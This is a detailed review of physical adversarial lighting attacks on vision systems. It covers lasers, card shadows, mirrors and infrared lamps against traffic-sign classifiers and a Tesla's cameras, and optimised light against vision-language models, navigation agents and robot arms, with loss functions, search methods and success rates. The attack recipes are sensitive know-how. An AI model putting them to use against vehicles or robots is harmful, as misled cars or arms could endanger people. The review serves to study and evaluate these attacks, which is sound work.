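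Some of the errors come from similar textures, as when a yellow beam on a king snake made the classifier label it "corn". In other cases, the light itself resembles something in the training data. Blue-green to green beams raised the share of images labelled "tennis ball" from 0.10% to 2.46%, and AdvLS often produced the label "hair slide" because many hair slides in ImageNet have shiny plastic crystals. Fooling a traffic-sign classifier is a different task because it has no labels for tennis balls or hair slides, so the light must make one sign look like another.

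The shadow team did test sign classifiers, using LISA-CNN on the 16 most common American signs in its dataset and GTSRB-CNN on 43 German signs. The table shows how often a shadow of a given strength caused an error.

| Lightness left in the shadow | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| 43% (average real shadow) | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| 60% | 88.8% | 80.4% |
| 70% | 72.7% | 66.7% |

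Both classifiers were right on at least 99% of the clean images, so the shadow caused almost all of these errors. The researchers had removed pictures of signs that were already dark or shaded, so the results apply to brightly lit signs. The program also needed more trial images when the shadow was paler. At 43% lightness it needed about 91 for LISA-CNN and 127 for GTSRB-CNN, and at 70% it needed about 293 and 343.

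In RFLA's software tests on six ImageNet classifiers, a thin line fooled the classifiers on an average of 77.9% of 1,000 photographs, a triangle on 98.0% and a hexagon on 99.5%. On 200 stop-sign pictures, GTSRB-CNN failed every time with any of the filled shapes, while LISA-CNN failed on 68.5% with a triangle and 97.5% with a hexagon. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hexagon may do better because it covers more of the sign. If so, a large part of the effect comes from hiding the sign's content rather than from the particular shape used.

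### Results with real light and shade

| Attack | Light | Target | Photographs or video frames | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beam | Outdoors | Stop sign | Not given | 77.4% |
| AdvLS, facing the sign | Daytime | Stop sign | 36 | 80.6% |
| AdvLS, 30 degrees to the side | Daytime | Stop sign | 36 | 77.8% |
| AdvLS, 45 degrees to the side | Daytime | Stop sign | 36 | 41.7% |
| Shadow | Sun | Speed limit 25 | 220 | 100% |
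| Shadow | Torch in a dark stairwell | Four speed limit signs | 100 each | 95–100% |
| RFLA | Sun | Six printed photographs | 48 | 81.3% |
| RFLA | Torch | Six printed photographs | 48 | 87.5% |

Hu and colleagues report 108 outdoor photographs, and their percentages are consistent with 36 at each angle, of which 29, 28 and 15 were successful attacks. They call AdvLS significantly more robust than the laser beam, but its 80.6% success rate exceeds the laser beam's 77.4% by only about one photograph in 36. The two teams also photographed different scenes, so this comparison can't show which attack is stronger. The drop at 45 degrees is much larger and more informative.

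The results also depended heavily on the classifier. Of the 29 front-on photographs that fooled ResNet50 in the AdvLS team's tests, all 29 also fooled DenseNet, but only three fooled Inception v3. Both laser teams used general-purpose classifiers, which should label a stop sign "street sign". The dots often changed the label to "park bench" or "lawn mower". It is hard to predict from these results how a car's sign recogniser would respond.

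Both laser attacks succeeded every time indoors. Duan and colleagues placed a banana, a conch shell and a stop sign against a black background because they were concerned that ordinary clutter might cause errors that they would wrongly attribute to the laser. They could not remove the clutter outdoors, so the 77.4% success rate there may include some such errors.

The shadow test resembles a car's approach more closely than the others do. Zhong and colleagues held a piece of card so that its shadow fell across an American "speed limit 25" sign, then filmed while moving towards it. The classifier misidentified the sign in all 220 frames, labelling it "speed limit 35" in 95.9% of them. A system could correct occasional errors by taking the most common label across many frames, but that wouldn't correct an error this consistent. Zhong and colleagues achieved this consistency with a second search,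 which made the first wrong label they found as stable as possible. An attacker still can't choose that label freely, because a shadow can only darken the sign.

In the stairwell, a torch replaced the sun. Three of the four signs were misclassified in every frame and the fourth in 95 of 100, though the wrong label varied more between frames. A "speed limit 45" sign was labelled "signal ahead" in 76% of frames. For the outdoor video, the researchers drew the box around the sign by hand, so the test did not involve a detector. That video is also a small sample because it covers only one sign, regardless of the number of frames.

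RFLA measured its success rates under real light on six printed pictures from an ImageNet-style dataset rather than on road signs. The researchers lit each picture with a rectangle in eight colours and photographed it from two metres away. They had optimised the rectangles for ResNet50, but the attack had exactly the same success rates against two other classifiers. For stop signs under reflected light, the paper shows examples that GTSRB-CNN misclassified but gives no success rate. The results are good evidence that a mirror can recreate the simulated shape closely enough to cause errors, but they don't establish how often this works on a roadside sign.

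### Is AdvLS the only attack that works in daytime?

Hu and colleagues present AdvLS as the first light-based physical attack to work in the daytime, as far as they know, and their conclusion calls it the only one. This is wrong on any ordinary reading, because their own introduction cites the shadow attack, which Zhong and colleagues describe as light-based and had already tested outdoors in sunlight. RFLA followed a year later and uses the sun as its light source.

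The claim could be true if limited to attacks that add artificial light. It would then distinguish AdvLS from the laser beam attack, which Duan and colleagues recommend for studying vision systems in poor light. Even so, the evidence is 108 photographs of a stop sign, with no measurement of how bright the day was. Wang and colleagues similarly overstated the case in 2023 when they wrote that existing optical attacks work only in the dark. The four studies they cite for this do not include AdvLS.

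Laser dots are plausibly bright enough to show up in daylight. A five-milliwatt green pointer, the power that Duan and colleagues used, emits about three lumens, compared with a projector's 2,000. But if all of that light falls in a dot one centimetre across, the dot receives roughly 38,000 lux. That is nearly four times the light of an overcast day and more than a third of full sun, and most of it reaches the camera's green channel. Stretching the same three lumens into a line one centimetre wide across a 60 cm sign would leave about 500 lux, or half a percent of full sun.

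At short range, a flat mirror can reflect nearly as much sunlight onto a patch of the sign as the patch receives directly, making it almost twice as bright as its surroundings. In full sun, the projector makes a patch only 1.02 times as bright as its surroundings. A coloured sheet removes some of the reflected light, so the patch brightens mainly in the colours the sheet lets through. The contrast is greater if the sign faces away from the sun.

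Two members of the AdvLS team were later more cautious about attacks with light. In *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2024), Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues say that making these attacks stealthy often makes them less robust.

### When the light or the view changes

The laser beam works best in the dark, while the shadow attack needs a single strong source of light. Under cloud or several street lamps, light reaches the sign from many directions and lightens the shadow. In the table of shadow strengths, the attack's success rate falls by about 25 percentage points on both classifiers when the shaded area keeps 70% of its lightness instead of 43%. A torch can cast the shadow instead of the sun, but only where other light is weak.

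The shadow also drifts as the sun moves. Zhong and colleagues simulated this for eight German speed limit signs, with a fixed card one metre in front of each. The wrong labels lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. In one example, the classifier labelled a "30" sign as "80" for two minutes, then as "20" for about 45 seconds, then correctly again. The researchers note that an attacker could use the drift to make the shadow harmful at only one time of day. Misleading cars for an hour would require a person or device to keep moving the card.

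These short periods are plausible because the sun crosses the sky at about 15 degrees an hour. The shadow of a card one metre from the sign shifts by about four millimetres a minute, or more if the light strikes the sign at a slant. From ten metres, it shifts by at least four centimetres a minute. The shadow's edge also blurs because the sun is about half a degree wide. The blur is about nine millimetres for a card at one metre and nine centimetres at ten, or about 15% of the width of a 60 cm sign, so the card must be close to the sign to cast a sharp triangle.

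Reflected sunlight drifts and blurs at the same rates, because the beam from a fixed mirror turns by the same angle as the sun moves. The mirror also needs a clear line to both the sun and the sign. Wang and colleagues say that fog and rain make the attack ineffective. When sunlight is unavailable, they use a torch, whose light again has to compete with ambient light.

Laser dots depend less on the weather than shadows do, but ten separate beams must all reach the sign and stay in place. The results at 45 degrees suggest that a pattern chosen for a head-on view doesn't work well when the camera is off to the side. Duan and colleagues name moving scenes as a weakness of the laser beam. *Embodied Laser Attack* (2023) tries to fix this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program adjusts the beam for each video frame, starting from the settings of the previous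 one. The reward favours narrow beams as well as wrong labels.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), who prefer stickers, argue in *The Outline of Deception* that attacks with light need strict lighting conditions and expensive equipment. Their examples include the laser beam, RFLA and a related method from *Adversarial Neon Beam* (2022). They are right about lighting, as the figures for shadows show. Their objection about cost applies to powerful projectors, but hardly to a piece of card, a mirror or a laser pointer.

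### Tests on newer systems

The four original studies are between three and five years old, and the classifiers they tested are older. No one seems to have published an independent repeat of their outdoor tests on current sign recognisers. Later researchers have mostly simulated a wider range of lighting or moved to other kinds of attack.

The closest follow-up to the shadow attack, *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous* (Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), changes the lighting of the whole sign by simulating sunlight, headlights and torches. The researchers searched for lighting that caused errors by estimating a gradient from small trial changes, the approach that had failed for the corners of a shadow. It may work better here because brightness changes smoothly, while a pixel is either inside a triangular shadow or outside it. Hsiao and colleagues report that the attack was effective on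 every real sign they tested. If ordinary headlights can cause such errors when someone searches for the worst case, they may sometimes do so by accident, but that would need to be measured separately.

In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) re-examined how sensitive sign classifiers are to shadows and small patches of light, along with obstructions. They added all of these in software, so their work does not show whether a shadow from a real card would still mislead a classifier.

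*On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (2024) describes a laser attack on traffic lights that exploits the reflectors inside the lamp housing, which scatter the laser light. A narrow beam therefore produces a large glowing area, and the attacker doesn't have to paint a shape on a flat surface. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) reports that the attack works from up to 25 metres away. The tests included recognition models from Apollo and Autoware, two software systems for self-driving vehicles, which are more realistic targets than an ImageNet classifier.

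More recent sign experiments also cover a wider range of conditions. Kühr tested an infrared attack on 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres and under varied lighting. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a text-to-image model to alter the appearance of the sign itself. The attack's success rate on a speed limit sign was 97.7% in sun, 98.8% under cloud and 96.6% at night. Across six detectors, from YOLOv3 to the much newer YOLOv11, the average success rate was 90%. An altered surface is present in any weather, so it avoids the main weakness of a shadow or a patch of sunlight, but it has to stay on the sign.

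*Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) describes an attack that uses patches of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. It reports a success rate of at least 60% against the sign recognition in two production cars, a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan E-Note. Commercial systems can therefore fail when reflected light changes how a sign looks, but this attack requires someone to stick the material on the sign first. Laser dots, a card's shadow and a mirror's reflection have not yet been tested on a car in a comparable way.

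## Lamps that mislead image-language models and robots

The sign classifiers in the earlier experiments choose from a fixed list of labels. Researchers have since tested lighting attacks and simulated rain on models that combine images with language. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text, such as a question about the image, and answers in text. Navigation agents and robot-arm models also take images and an instruction, but they output movements.

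Failure is harder to define for these models than for a classifier. Two good captions of the same photograph may share few words, so researchers use another language model to score how well a caption fits. A navigation agent fails if it does not stop at its goal within the time limit. It can take a wrong turn and still succeed, because it may be able to correct its course using the next camera image. A robot arm can also make a mistake and still succeed, but researchers measure how far it strays from its normal path as well, since a wide swing could hit someone.

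Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) put a triangle of coloured light on objects and tested vision-language models on the pictures (*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*). Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) changed the room lighting around simulated navigation agents (*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*). Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) aimed a spotlight at a robot arm's workspace (*Lights, Camera, Malfunction*).

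| Attack | What the attacker controls | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSLA | Place, size, shape and colour of one triangle of light | Four CLIP models, six VLMs | 300 photographs in software; short videos of real objects |
| SILA and DILA | Brightness of a single light for the whole home, and when it goes on or off | Two navigation agents | 572 episodes, all simulated |
| FLARE | Colour, brightness, height and cone angle of one fixed spotlight | Three robot-arm models | 500 simulated episodes per set of tasks; 40 or 80 real trials per condition |

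All three attacks are black-box, but they need different outputs. MSLA uses the probability of each label, SILA and DILA use the agent's position and heading, and FLARE uses the arm's path.

### A coloured triangle in the picture

MSLA (multimodal semantic lighting attacks) places the corners of its triangle on a circle, as RFLA did, but the search chooses all three corner angles freely. The other six of its nine numbers set the circle's centre and radius, and the triangle's colour. The radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers no more than about 5% of a square picture.

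The search runs on CLIP, a type of model that compares images with pieces of text. One part of CLIP, the image encoder, turns the picture into a list of numbers. Another part does the same for each candidate label, and CLIP picks the label whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. Zhao and colleagues used 80 everyday labels. For each candidate triangle, their program computes

$$\mathcal{L} = \log(p + \epsilon) - H$$

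where $p$ is the probability that CLIP gives to the correct label and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many labels. A genetic algorithm looks for the triangle with the lowest $\mathcal{L}$, which makes the correct label unlikely and leaves CLIP without a clear alternative. It keeps 50 candidates for up to 200 generations, or about 10,000 trial images per photograph, and stops as soon as the correct label loses first place.

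The 300 photographs came from an earlier, software-only attack. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) simulated three point lights, either optimised or random, and used an image generator to redraw each photograph under the new lighting. The table shows the share of photographs that each CLIP model labelled correctly.

| CLIP model | Clean | Random relighting | Optimised relighting | MSLA |
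|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

Zhao and colleagues report an attack success rate of 82% against OpenAI CLIP, measured as the drop in accuracy in percentage points. As a share of the photographs the model had labelled correctly, the drop is about 88%.

Random relighting alone produced between a third and three-fifths of the drop that Liu and colleagues achieved with optimised lights. Part of this smaller drop may come from the image generator, which can alter details as well as light when it redraws a picture. Zhao and colleagues did not test random triangles, so the MSLA column doesn't show how much the search contributes.

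Zhao and colleagues also compared two quantities for the program to minimise. OpenCLIP still labelled 44% of the photographs correctly when the program minimised the plain probability $p$, and 31% when it minimised the logarithm of $p$. They prefer the logarithm because it stays sensitive when $p$ is small. But their genetic algorithm chooses parents by comparing candidates, and the logarithm never changes which of two candidates has the lower value. Something else must have differed between the two runs, so a gap of 13 points in these tests is weak evidence that one version of the attack is better than another.

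To test captioning and question answering, Zhao and colleagues gave six open VLMs, including versions of LLaVA and BLIP-2, pictures they had already optimised against CLIP. GPT-4 scored the responses. Caption scores fell by 16 to 28 points, and the share of correct answers fell by 38 to 57 points. LLaVA-1.5 went from 68% correct to 24%, and OpenFlamingo from 45% to 3%. One model counted about 100 bears in a picture of three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that question answering suffers more because it depends on precise details. The scoring may also contribute, because a half-right caption can still earn some points.

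In the earlier study, random relighting lowered the share of correct answers by 3 to 15 percentage points, and optimised relighting lowered it by 20 to 26. So the triangle is probably more disruptive than a general change of light. The attack also worked on the VLMs, partly because they contain the same image encoders as the CLIP models used in the search. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a system uses would lack this advantage.

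The real-world tests used a torch, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out. Zhao and colleagues measured the sheet's colour through the camera, started the search from that colour, and then filmed each lit object for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. One VLM described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink", and another mistook a computer mouse for a remote control. Zhao and colleagues give the share of misclassified frames for individual videos but no overall success rate. OpenAI CLIP, the most vulnerable model in the software tests, was one of the less affected in the videos. The videos show that a torch can cause such errors, but the percentages from the software tests are a poor guide to how often this happens.

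### Room lighting and wrong turns

Li and colleagues tested two agents, SPOC and FLaRe, in simulated homes. SPOC learned by imitating the shortest routes to a goal, and FLaRe is a version of SPOC with further training by trial and error. The agents had to find an object in 200 episodes, fetch one in another 200 and visit every room in 172. (The study's stated total of 576 doesn't match these counts.)

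The first attack, SILA (static indoor lighting-based attack), sets one brightness for a whole episode. In each round, the program runs the episode twice, once with slightly brighter light and once with slightly darker light, and calculates for each run

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T}\, d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the agent's distance from the goal at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The weight $t/T$ makes late errors count more, because an agent can often correct an early one. In an episode of 100 steps, being two metres further from the goal adds 0.2 to the sum at step 10 but 1.8 at step 90. The program then usually moves the brightness in the direction with the higher sum, with an occasional step the other way to avoid getting stuck. It stops once the agent fails.

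The second attack, DILA (dynamic indoor lighting-based attack), switches the light on and off during the episode at the brightness found with SILA. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Agent and task | Random brightness | Optimised brightness (SILA) | Switching at random moments | Switching at chosen moments (DILA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find object | 23.23% | 60.38% | 85.85% | 96.23% |
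| SPOC, fetch object | 75.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| SPOC, visit rooms | 23.75% | 52.44% | 69.51% | 70.73% |
| FLaRe, find object | 12.20% | 47.27% | 47.88% | 52.73% |
| FLaRe, fetch object | 17.27% | 68.81% | 74.31% | 93.58% |
| FLaRe, visit rooms | 15.08% | 57.48% | 70.08% | 74.80% |

Random brightness caused failures in 12.20% to 75.00% of cases, and optimised brightness in 47.27% to 100%. Both upper limits come from SPOC's object-fetching task. Without it, the ranges are about 12% to 24% for random brightness and 47% to 69% for optimised brightness, which better reflects the usual difference.

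This difference overstates what the search adds, because the random baseline had one attempt per episode while SILA could try many brightness levels and stop at the first failure. Suppose a random brightness makes SPOC miss its object 23% of the time, and that repeated attempts are independent. After four attempts, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.77^4 \approx 65\%$$

which is already more than SILA's 60.38%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since some episodes are harder than others, so it would probably take more than four. But a fair baseline would have allowed the same number of random attempts.

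Some failures may have nothing to do with the light. The reported percentages imply that SPOC found its object in 99 of the 200 unaltered episodes in some runs and in 106 in others. The counts most likely differ because the agent picks its actions partly at random, so it will sometimes fail an episode on a second attempt under the same light. A search that stops at the first failure would count these chance failures as successful attacks.

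In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues ran SPOC at fixed brightness levels between 0 and 2 in the simulator's units. SPOC's success rate varied irregularly with brightness, and the best and worst levels differed by less than ten percentage points. No single level was very harmful overall, so SILA's high success rate depends on finding a different harmful level for each episode.

A fairer comparison is with an attack on wall textures, which also searches over many attempts. The texture attack's success rate (ASR) was 37.57% to 87.50%, and SILA beat it by 2 to 15 percentage points on every task. This is reasonable evidence that changing brightness is no less useful to an attacker than changing wall textures, at least in a simulator.

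### Why switching at chosen moments compounds errors

Before each step, DILA's program makes two versions of the agent's camera image, one with the light as it is and one with the light switched. It feeds both to the agent's model and calculates which way the agent would face after each resulting action. The program switches the light if doing so would turn the agent further from the goal.

After a single wrong turn, such as away from the right doorway, an agent sees a different room and chooses its next move from there. The agent also bases each decision on all its images so far, so a dark frame can still affect its choices after the light comes back on. The program keeps looking for the next switch that would increase the error, which gives the agent little chance to recover. SPOC's object searches lasted an average of 115 steps without an attack, 131 with SILA and 234 with DILA.

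The effect of timing depends on the agent and the task. When SPOC had to find an object, random switching raised the ASR by 25 points over SILA, and choosing when to switch added another ten. When FLaRe had to fetch an object, random switching added about six points, and choosing when to switch added another 19. Timing added one to five points on three of the other four tasks, and on the fourth the ASR was already 100%.

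The most effective version also requires the light to flicker a lot. In SPOC's object search, one switch per episode raised the ASR only from 60.38% to 63.21%, and three raised it to 65.09%. The 96.23% in the table requires unlimited switches. Li and colleagues modelled the attack on everyday use of lights, but people rarely switch a light on and off dozens of times while a robot crosses the room. A single switch had a larger effect on FLaRe when it was fetching objects, raising the ASR from 68.81% to 84.40%.

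A real attacker would have to know the agent's goal, track its position and heading, and predict how it would respond to an image its camera has not yet taken. All of this is easy in a simulator, which can also restart an episode from the same position. Li and colleagues ran no tests in a real home, where daylight and separate lamps would make the lighting less uniform than the single light they controlled.

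### A fixed spotlight over a robot arm

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as to put a ball in a bin, and outputs movements for a robot arm. In FLARE, Watanabe and colleagues shine a spotlight on the middle of the arm's workspace. Six numbers set the light's hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and cone angle. The lamp's horizontal position stays fixed.

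The attacker must use the same settings for every episode. This is a stricter limit than in the other two studies, in which the program could choose new light for every photograph or episode. For each episode, the program calculates

$$L = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\lVert P_t - P'_t\rVert + 2\,\lVert P_T - P'_T\rVert + 5F$$

where $P_t$ and $P'_t$ are the positions of the arm's gripper at step $t$ without and with the spotlight, and $S$ is the maximum number of steps. The second term measures how far apart the final positions are, and $F$ is 1 if the task fails and 0 if it doesn't. A high score therefore means that the arm both fails and strays a long way. The program tries 300 settings. It draws the first 50 at random, then uses Bayesian optimisation, which proposes new settings based on which earlier ones scored well.

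Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, without varying the lighting. They tested it on three sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 500 episodes per set. They also attacked a larger public model, OpenVLA, but report no results with random spotlights for it. The table shows how often the arm completed its task.

| Task set | SmolVLA, normal light | SmolVLA, random spotlight | SmolVLA, optimised spotlight | OpenVLA, normal light | OpenVLA, optimised spotlight |
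|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 1.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 64.8% | 11.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 54.8% | 10.4% |

Random spotlights already caused most of SmolVLA's failures, so optimising the spotlight raised the failure rate only a little, but it made the arm stray much further. On LIBERO-10, the average distance from the normal path in failed episodes rose from 18.5 cm with random spotlights to 36.3 cm with the optimised one, and the largest distance rose from 61.6 cm to 115.5 cm. An arm more than a metre off its path could hit a person or an object that its operator thought was out of reach.

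Watanabe and colleagues' search covers every hue at any saturation, although they describe the changes in lighting as minor. A model trained under only one kind of lighting might well fail under a strong red lamp. Training SmolVLA on randomly recoloured images made it far more resistant, but also led it to ignore colour.

Other work shows that this fragility is common but not universal. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open VLAs in simulation under changes in brightness, direction, colour and shadow that were not optimised to mislead them. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 4.4%, while a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, fell only from 97.1% to 85.8%. Fei and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a second camera on the robot's wrist, which is close to the object and less affected by the room's lighting. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 68.2%.

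In FLARE, the light misled a real robot arm even though the arm had a camera on its wrist as well as one in front. Watanabe and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ for two tasks, putting a red ball in a bin and choosing between a red and a blue ball as instructed. They took candidate light settings from the simulator, limited to red, green or blue, and used the one that worked best on the real arm. The cameras adjusted their exposure and white balance automatically, as they would in normal use.

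| Model and task | Trials per condition | Success in normal light | Success under spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, single red ball | 40 | 67.5% | 0.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, single red ball | 40 | 77.5% | 25.0% |
| SmolVLA, red or blue ball | 80 | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, red or blue ball | 80 | 47.5% | 18.8% |

These are large effects for a lamp that doesn't move or change. Even with only 40 trials, SmolVLA's true success rate on the single red ball was probably below 9%. Most failures under the coloured spotlight came from problems with the movement rather than from confusing red and blue. Picking up the wrong ball caused only 22.2% of SmolVLA's failures and 35.4% of those of $\pi_{0.5}$.

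The physical test had no random spotlight either, so any strong coloured light may cause some of the effect. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) supports this. It reports 25 trials per task on real robots, under five lighting conditions that no attacker had optimised. Every model did notably worse on two tasks that required picking out particular blocks, and the best model completed them 48% and 68% of the time.

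### Larger commercial models

None of the three studies attacked a large commercial model. MSLA used GPT-4 only to judge other models' answers. The six VLMs it tested have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and are several generations old. The robot models are also open, so researchers can download them and run them as often as they like.

Zhao and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that larger models may be more robust. They base it on LLaVA-1.6, which lost about 16 points on captions, and the smaller OpenFlamingo, which lost 28. But LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, lost 22 points, while InstructBLIP, with 4.1 billion, lost only 17. The range of sizes is also too small to support predictions about much larger models.

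MSLA would also be harder to use against a commercial system. Its search needs probabilities for a fixed list of labels, but a chat service normally returns text, and the company may not disclose which image encoder the model uses. An attacker could still optimise the light on an open model and hope that it also misleads the commercial one.

Newer commercial models may resist such transferred attacks better, judging by a different kind of attack. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered image-text pairs digitally, using an older open model to guide the changes. One of its attacks succeeded 69.0% of the time against GPT-4.1 Nano and 32.9% against GPT-5 Nano. For the Mini versions, the rates were 68.6% and 47.4%. These are the small models in each series, and the attack altered pixels digitally rather than shining a lamp on a scene. The results are still a good reason not to apply MSLA's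 percentages to current systems or assume that those systems are immune.

There is some evidence that poor light affects commercial models even without an attacker. In *DarkQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) put roughly 9,400 questions about indoor scenes to open and commercial VLMs, using software to darken the images to as little as 1/512 of the original light. Every model did worse as the images got darker. Brightening the images with software sometimes helped but never restored the original accuracy.

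Ordinary changes of light seem to affect some newer open VLMs less. In *VLAN* (2026), a navigation study, InternVL3.5-8B succeeded in 43.3% of daytime scenes, 42.0% of night scenes and 36.8% of dusk scenes. These differences are much smaller than the drops under MSLA or FLARE, but an attacker searches for the most harmful light. To find out how such optimised light affects a commercial model, researchers would have to attack one directly and compare the results with those from an equal number of random attempts.

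## Near-infrared light that cameras see and people do not

A passer-by could notice the projections, laser dots and spotlights described so far. Near-infrared light avoids this risk because people cannot see it, but the attack works only on cameras without an infrared-cut filter.

### Why silicon registers near-infrared

An image sensor is made of silicon, which turns light into electric charge. A photon, the smallest unit of light, can free an electron in silicon only if it carries at least about 1.1 electronvolts of energy. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly

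$$E = \frac{1240}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength in nanometres, so silicon responds to wavelengths of up to about 1,100 nanometres. Human vision stops at about 700. Light at 808 nanometres carries 1.5 electronvolts, which is enough for the sensor, but hardly anyone can see it. The thermal radiation from a person's body, at around 10,000 nanometres, carries only 0.12 and has no effect on silicon.

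The sensor's red filters let through more near-infrared light just beyond the visible range than its other colour filters do. White balance also usually amplifies red and blue more than green, which pushes the recorded colour towards magenta.

In 2021, Wang, Yao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind RFLA) tested this on two Sony sensors in *I Can See the Light*. Both sensors registered lamps at 850 and 940 nanometres as magenta. The researchers also asked 100 men and 100 women whether they could see infrared light. Seven of them could see wavelengths above 780 nanometres, and none could see any above 900. An attacker who wants to be sure of going unnoticed would therefore choose a longer wavelength, but cameras register it more weakly. Wang and colleagues mainly used 780 to 850 nanometres, so a few people might have seen their lamps.

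### Lamps aimed at cars and lasers aimed at signs

Wang and colleagues pointed infrared lamps at the cameras of a Tesla Model 3, and the car detected a red traffic light where its driver saw none. On another self-driving platform, they disrupted the software that tracks the car's position. This software picks out distinctive points in each frame, finds them again in the next and calculates how far the car has moved. It often picked the bright lamps as these points, so an attacker could distort the result by moving a lamp or switching it off.

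The same researchers claim that a camera cannot detect infrared light reflected from other objects, because surfaces absorb more infrared than visible light. This may be true of weak lamps, but later attacks depend on such reflections. Sato and colleagues shone an infrared laser at road signs and tested the attack on four infrared-sensitive cameras. The success rate reached 100% indoors with a stationary camera and was at least 80.5% outdoors from a moving car. In a separate test, a 26-milliwatt laser fooled a classifier every time from 25 metres away.

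A laser spot gives the attacker little control over the pattern on the sign. Zimmer and colleagues say earlier infrared attacks could therefore cause only untargeted errors. Their attack is meant to produce a particular wrong label.

### A lamp behind a printed film

Zimmer and colleagues put a transparent film with printed squares in front of a 12-watt infrared lamp and aimed the lamp at a sign. The squares block the infrared light, so the matching parts of the sign keep their normal colours while the rest shifts towards red or purple. They say the device costs under $50, compared with tens of thousands of dollars for an infrared projector.

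To simulate this on ordinary photographs, they calculate the colour of a point under the lamp as

$$\mathrm{IR}_c = \mathrm{VIS}_c + \rho_c\,\mathrm{VIS}_r$$

where $c$ is the red, green or blue channel, $\mathrm{VIS}_c$ is the point's normal value in that channel and $\mathrm{VIS}_r$ is its normal red value. The factor $\rho_c$ sets the strength of the shift. Suppose it is 0.6 for red and 0.3 for green and blue. A grey-white point with the values (120, 120, 120) becomes (192, 156, 156), which is pinkish. A black point at (20, 20, 20) becomes (32, 26, 26) and still looks black. The formula assumes that paint which reflects a lot of red light also reflects a lot of infrared. That is not true of every pigment, since some black dyes reflect infrared well.

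The researchers measured $\rho_c$ by photographing signs with the lamp on and off, in ambient light of 100 to 6,000 lux. They fitted one curve per color channel. The shift is largest in the red channel. It weakens in all three channels as the ambient light increases, because the lamp's power is fixed and the camera shortens its exposure.

The photographs in sign datasets vary in exposure, which would make the simulated shift too strong in some and too weak in others. The program therefore first rescales the lightness $L$ of each picture:

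$$L' = L \cdot \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{data}}}{\bar{L}_x}$$

Here $\bar{L}_x$ is the average lightness of the picture and $\bar{L}_{\text{data}}$ is the average for the whole dataset. If a picture averages 30 and the dataset 50, every lightness value rises by two-thirds. Zimmer and colleagues print the fraction upside down, which would make dark pictures darker. This is probably a misprint, since they describe the aim as making the exposures similar.

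They checked the simulation against real photographs of signs under the lamp. Attacks on the real infrared images succeeded every time, compared with 88% to 94% on the simulated ones, depending on the number of squares. They conclude that the simulation is close to the real effect but understates it. The match is looser than they suggest, because the search needed two to eleven times as many trial images in the simulation.

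### Choosing the squares

The software tests used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into squares of two by two pixels. This gives 256 positions, and in the main tests the program chose 192 of them to block, leaving only about a quarter of the grid exposed to infrared light. Single pixels and squares of four by four pixels both did worse on average. For the real projections, the researchers used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with squares of 14 by 14, which also gives 256 positions. This grid is coarser than the one of 1,024 squares they use to illustrate the method.

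For a targeted attack, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x')$$

where $f_t(x')$ is the classifier's confidence in the chosen wrong label $t$ for the altered picture $x'$, and the first term is its highest confidence in any other label. Once $\mathcal{L}$ is negative, the chosen label has won and the search stops.

The program starts with randomly placed squares. In each round it replaces some of them with new random ones and keeps the change if $\mathcal{L}$ falls. The number replaced in round $i$ is

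$$k(i) = \left\lceil \frac{k}{2}\, e^{\frac{\ln(2/k)}{Q}\, i} \right\rceil$$

where $k$ is the total number of squares and $Q$ is the maximum number of rounds. With 192 squares and 1,000 rounds, the program replaces 96 squares at the start, ten halfway through and one at the end. It makes large changes while almost any pattern might help, then small ones to refine a pattern that nearly works.

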